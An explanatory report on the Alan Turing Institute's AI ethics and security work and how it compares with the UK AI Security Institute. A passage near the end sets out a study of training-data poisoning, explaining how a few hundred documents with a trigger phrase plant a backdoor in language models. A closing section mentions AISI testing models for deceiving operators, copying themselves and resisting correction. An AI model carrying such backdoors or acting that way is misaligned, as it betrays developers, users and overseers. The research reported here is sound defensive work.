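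This kind of sovereignty has limits. The obvious place to train a British model is the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers for researchers, companies and public bodies. Its first stage cost £250m and centred on Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol, and the government has promised more than £1bn to make it 20 times larger by 2030, according to Salmon. But Isambard-AI runs on chips from Nvidia, an American company. A foreign government could make the next British model harder to train, though it could not recall a finished one.

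Industry is also building a sovereign model. In June 2026 the British firm Cosine signed up BT, HSBC, BAE and others to build Lumen Sovereign, a large model trained on Isambard-AI (Constantin, 2026, *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*). Kyle wanted the institute to do what industry could not or would not do, so Cosine's project calls into question whether an institute model would meet his test. A smaller open model for start-ups and public services might still pass, particularly if Cosine keeps Lumen Sovereign's weights private or charges more than these users can afford.

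Whether it happens will depend largely on money. In October 2026 the Council for Science and Technology, whose 2013 letter to David Cameron led to the institute's creation, urged ministers to develop a plan for AI sovereignty. It warned that Britain risked becoming a "high-value AI customer" without urgent action (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*). SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* put the government's plan at £1.1bn. The institute hopes to have a first model in 2027-28. Its core grant for that year is £21m, which also has to cover rent.

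## What does the institute do on AI safety and ethics, and how does it differ from the AI Security Institute?

Most of the institute's work on AI ethics concerns systems that councils, banks and welfare offices already use. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the most advanced AI models for dangers such as helping people build weapons, sometimes before release. The two had fairly distinct jobs until 2025, when ministers steered both further towards national security. The Turing's online safety and public policy work shrank, while its security policy centre, CETaS, continued.

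### Guidance for people who use AI

The institute set up a Public Policy Programme in May 2018 to help governments use data and AI, according to *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2022). A year later David Leslie, who leads its ethics research, wrote *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* for teams that design and run AI systems. It became the government's official guidance on responsible AI in the public sector, according to SXSW London's *David Leslie*. Under the guidance, teams first decide whether a project is ethically acceptable, then build it around the principles of fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency. They also record who made each decision and why, so that an official can later explain a result or trace an error.

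The institute and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, co-wrote *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020). The guidance describes six kinds of explanation that an organisation can give to someone affected by a decision: the reasoning behind it, who is responsible, what data was used, how the organisation checked for fairness, how accurate and safe the system is, and what effects it may have. The organisation chooses the kinds that matter most in its case, which might be fairness for a rejected job applicant or accuracy for a patient. The guidance is not binding, but a company that ignores it takes a risk because the regulator helped write it.

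In October 2022 the institute opened the AI Standards Hub with the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory. Technical standards set out agreed methods for tasks such as testing a system for bias. Large companies tend to dominate the committees that write them. The hub offers a searchable database and training so that smaller firms, charities and public bodies can use the standards and help to write them.

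### HUDERIA, step by step

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, asked the institute to propose a way of assessing how an AI system might affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Leslie and five colleagues wrote the proposal. The Council's AI committee adopted the resulting method, HUDERIA, in November 2024, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026).

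Suppose a welfare ministry wants software to decide who is eligible for a disability benefit. It would go through four stages:

1. **Context-based risk analysis.** The team writes down what the software is for, what data it learned from and whom it could affect. It looks for warning signs, such as past decisions that treated some claimants unfairly. For each possible harm it estimates the seriousness, the number of people affected, whether anyone could undo the harm, and the probability. It also asks whether the ministry needs AI for this at all. A team with a low-risk system can stop here, but this one could not.
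2. **Stakeholder engagement.** The team consults claimants and disability groups. It also considers its own blind spots, since engineers who have never claimed a benefit may not know how people get refused.
3. **Risk and impact assessment.** The team revises its estimates in light of what it heard. It might have assumed that back payments would put a wrongful refusal right, and then learn that some claimants would lose their homes while they waited.
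4. **Mitigation plan.** The best option is to avoid a harm, followed by reducing it, restoring people to their earlier position and, last, compensating them. The ministry could let the software approve claims but leave every refusal to an official. It would also set up a route for complaints.

The team then repeats the assessment as the software, the benefit rules or the claimants change.

HUDERIA has no legal force and no fixed formula for combining the four estimates. Two careful teams could therefore reach different answers, and a ministry set on buying the software could rate its harms as minor. The Council of Europe runs a two-day course in which officials practise on a model case developed with the Turing, according to its *HUDERIA Academy*. The course shows some demand for the method, but a government changing or dropping a system because of it would be better evidence of its value.

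### Asking the public

In March 2025 the institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, published *How do people feel about AI?*, a representative survey of 3,513 UK residents. Some 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey in 2022-23. Two thirds had come across some AI-related harm, such as false information or fraud, at least a few times. 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

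The 88% is weak evidence, because few people would want to keep a product that the question describes as seriously harmful. The ten-point rise in support for regulation is more informative. Averages also hid some large differences between groups. Police use of facial recognition worried 39% of the public, but 57% of Black respondents.

*How not to build an AI Institute* dismissed the institute's earlier opinion surveys as "unremarkable". It also said much of the ethics work restated well-known problems and could have come from any number of think tanks. The essay contrasted this with the Vector Institute in Toronto, which built an open-source tool that finds and corrects biased training data. The criticism probably fits some of the reports, but it fits HUDERIA and the guidance on explanations less well. An international body commissioned HUDERIA, a regulator co-wrote the guidance, and both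 were meant for organisations that had to make decisions about AI.

### What survived the cuts

UnHerd reported that online safety was among the subjects that lost projects in 2025. The Public Policy Programme lost both its leaders that July.

Leslie's ethics research seems to have continued in some form. SXSW London, which first ran in June 2025, lists him as the institute's director of ethics and responsible innovation research, but the title doesn't show how many people still work for him. In October 2026 an advert in the Alan Turing Institute's *Vacancy Search Results* gave the main research areas as environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental AI. It didn't mention ethics, public policy or health. Ethics no longer looks like a priority, although the advert isn't a full account of the institute's work and ethicists may be working inside other programmes.

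CETaS, the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, fared much better and was still publishing in November 2026. It studies how new technology affects national security and advises officials on how to respond. Its researchers found 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation during the 2024 British general election, and 11 in that year's European and French elections combined. They found no sign that these had changed a result, but warned that voters were becoming unsure which genuine material to trust. In 2025 CETaS studied criminals' use of AI and recommended a dedicated taskforce in the National Crime Agency.

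Even the institute's critics praise CETaS. A security researcher at Google DeepMind, quoted anonymously in *How not to build an AI Institute*, called it "the best bit of Turing". The essay credited CETaS's ties to industry and the intelligence agencies. Those ties help its researchers understand what the agencies need, but may also make it harder to criticise the agencies in public.

### The AI Security Institute

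AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 and gave an initial £100m. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, made it permanent that November as the AI Safety Institute. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Its staff would test models for harm to society, weak safeguards, abilities that criminals or terrorists could misuse, and behaviour that could lead to humans losing control. It would not be a regulator, declare any model safe or decide whether a company could release one.

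In February 2025 Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). In a letter to the chair of a Commons committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The 2023 plan for AISI had also included biased outputs and discrimination, and had said AISI would build on work on such problems by the Turing and other bodies. In July 2025 Kyle asked the Turing to put defence first. Both of Britain's public AI institutes therefore moved away from bias and discrimination that year, leaving more of that work to regulators, universities and charities.

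AISI was part of DSIT until July 2026, when Andy Burnham's new government abolished the department. According to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, AISI moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, while UKRI, which funds the Turing, went to the new business department. The two institutes now depend on different ministers, who may find it harder to stop them duplicating each other's work.

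In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but kept it from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That spring AISI also found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a company network much faster than a skilled human, who would need about 20 hours. In June a minister told the Lords that AISI had also tested Anthropic's Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

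AISI depends on the companies' cooperation for this because it cannot compel them to hand over a model or fix a flaw. They also do not tell its researchers how they trained their best systems. AISI keeps much of its own research private, so outsiders can check only part of it.

| | Alan Turing Institute | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Charity and company limited by guarantee | Part of central government |
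| Budget | £20m core grant for 2026-27; total income was £49.0m in 2024-25 | £360m of government money, over an unspecified period |
| Staff | 433 on average in 2024-25, before most of the redundancies | Roughly 100 in May 2026, according to The Star |
| Main task | Research and training, now centred on national resilience | Testing advanced models and finding ways to reduce their risks |
| Unreleased models | No known routine access | Voluntary access, including to Mythos and Fable |
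| Independence | Trustees set the strategy, but most income is public | Answers to ministers; relies on AI companies for access |

The staff figure for the AI Security Institute (AISI) is probably low, since AISI reports more than 100 technical staff, excluding those in policy and operations. AISI has clearly had generous funding for its size, but the £360m can't be fairly compared with the Turing's yearly income without knowing how many years it covers.

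In November 2024 Kyle said that planned legislation on advanced AI would make companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, further from ministers. The 2026 reorganisation moved it closer to them instead. A law would have to give AISI a legal right to examine models, or a separate legal identity, to change its status. One that only required companies to publish safety plans or report accidents would leave AISI much as it is.

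### Why not use the Turing?

The government gave several reasons for creating AISI in a 2023 paper. Most tests of the leading models took place inside the companies that made them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests required secret knowledge about weapons, which only governments had. Ministers also wanted experts of their own, because they could not make good policy on a technology that the companies understood far better. And the Taskforce had already recruited a team and obtained promises of access from the companies.

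These are good reasons for public testing, but they do not fully explain why the Turing could not have done it. The institute already worked with GCHQ, so secrecy alone did not rule it out.

Critics have inferred that ministers had lost faith in the Turing. *How not to build an AI Institute* attributed AISI's creation to dissatisfaction with the advice that universities had given, though it cited no document or official. Times Higher Education reported in June 2023 that Blair and Hague had called for the Turing to be wound down. The government had announced the Taskforce two months before their call, so the call cannot have been the cause, but it does show that some influential people had given up on the Turing before AISI became permanent.

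Control probably mattered at least as much. In 2023 the Turing's founders still had their veto, and ministers could not instruct its trustees. A team inside government could start quickly and change course when the prime minister wanted. It could also pay more. AISI staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000, while in October 2026 the Turing was offering £96,000 to £115,000 for a "distinguished scientist" to work on language models. But AISI's closeness to ministers makes it less free than a charity to publish findings that embarrass the government.

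### Where the two overlap

The review for EPSRC had found the Turing's relationship with AISI unsettled. In July 2025 Feryal Clark, then a junior minister, gave Parliament the official account of their roles in *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (Clark, 2025). She said AISI was there to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and the Turing to do research, build skills and inform public debate, and she called their work "complementary". She also mentioned Kyle's proposal to shift the Turing towards security, which would blur this fairly clear division. Both bodies now study cyberattacks and disinformation, and in 2026 both had leaders from the intelligence world: George Williamson at the Turing and Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, as AISI's interim director.

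The Turing and AISI also work together through the Laboratory for AI Security Research, whose partners also include GCHQ and the University of Oxford. The government launched the laboratory in November 2024 with £8.2m to study how hostile states might use AI and how to protect AI systems from attack.

In October 2025, researchers from the Turing, AISI and Anthropic published a study of "poisoning", in which an attacker plants harmful documents in a language model's training text. The attacker aims to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a secret trigger phrase appears in its input. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which would be very hard for large models because they are trained on so much text.

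Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Larger models got proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens, or word fragments. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each made of a snippet of ordinary text, the trigger and then gibberish. They trained each set-up three times, for 72 models in all, and checked whether the trigger made a model produce gibberish.

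The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If an attacker had needed to supply 0.1% of the text, as previously assumed, the attack would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

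The researchers found the same pattern in smaller experiments, including one in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German. It also held in fine-tuning, the later stage when developers shape a model's behaviour. A fixed number of bad examples made models comply with harmful requests, even when the researchers used 100 times as much clean data.

Developers can no longer assume that a large volume of training text will protect their models, but the study does not show that anyone can sabotage a commercial chatbot with 250 web pages. The largest model tested was far smaller than today's leading systems, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted early would survive companies' later safety training, and more training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. An attacker would also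 have to get the documents past the developer's filters.

Six of the 13 authors worked at the Turing. One of them, Ed Chapman, worked with Xander Davies of AISI to design the early experiments behind the main hypothesis, and Anthropic's researchers then ran the largest tests. The Turing was late to start working on language models, but this work was useful.

### Williamson on extinction

In October 2026, Stan reported, Williamson said he had seen no convincing evidence for the percentages that some people in the industry give for the chance of AI wiping out humanity. AISI's founding remit, by contrast, includes the possible loss of human control over AI. In its 2023 paper, the government said some experts thought such a loss could be catastrophic and permanent.

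The two positions are compatible. AISI's researchers can test whether a model deceives its operators, copies itself, resists correction or behaves differently when it recognises a test, all without estimating the chance of extinction. Williamson is right that the percentages rest on judgement, since there are no past cases to count. But a risk that is hard to measure is not necessarily small, and the difficulty of measuring it is a good reason to do the tests. Williamson's focus on national resilience suggests that the Turing will leave most of that work to AISI.
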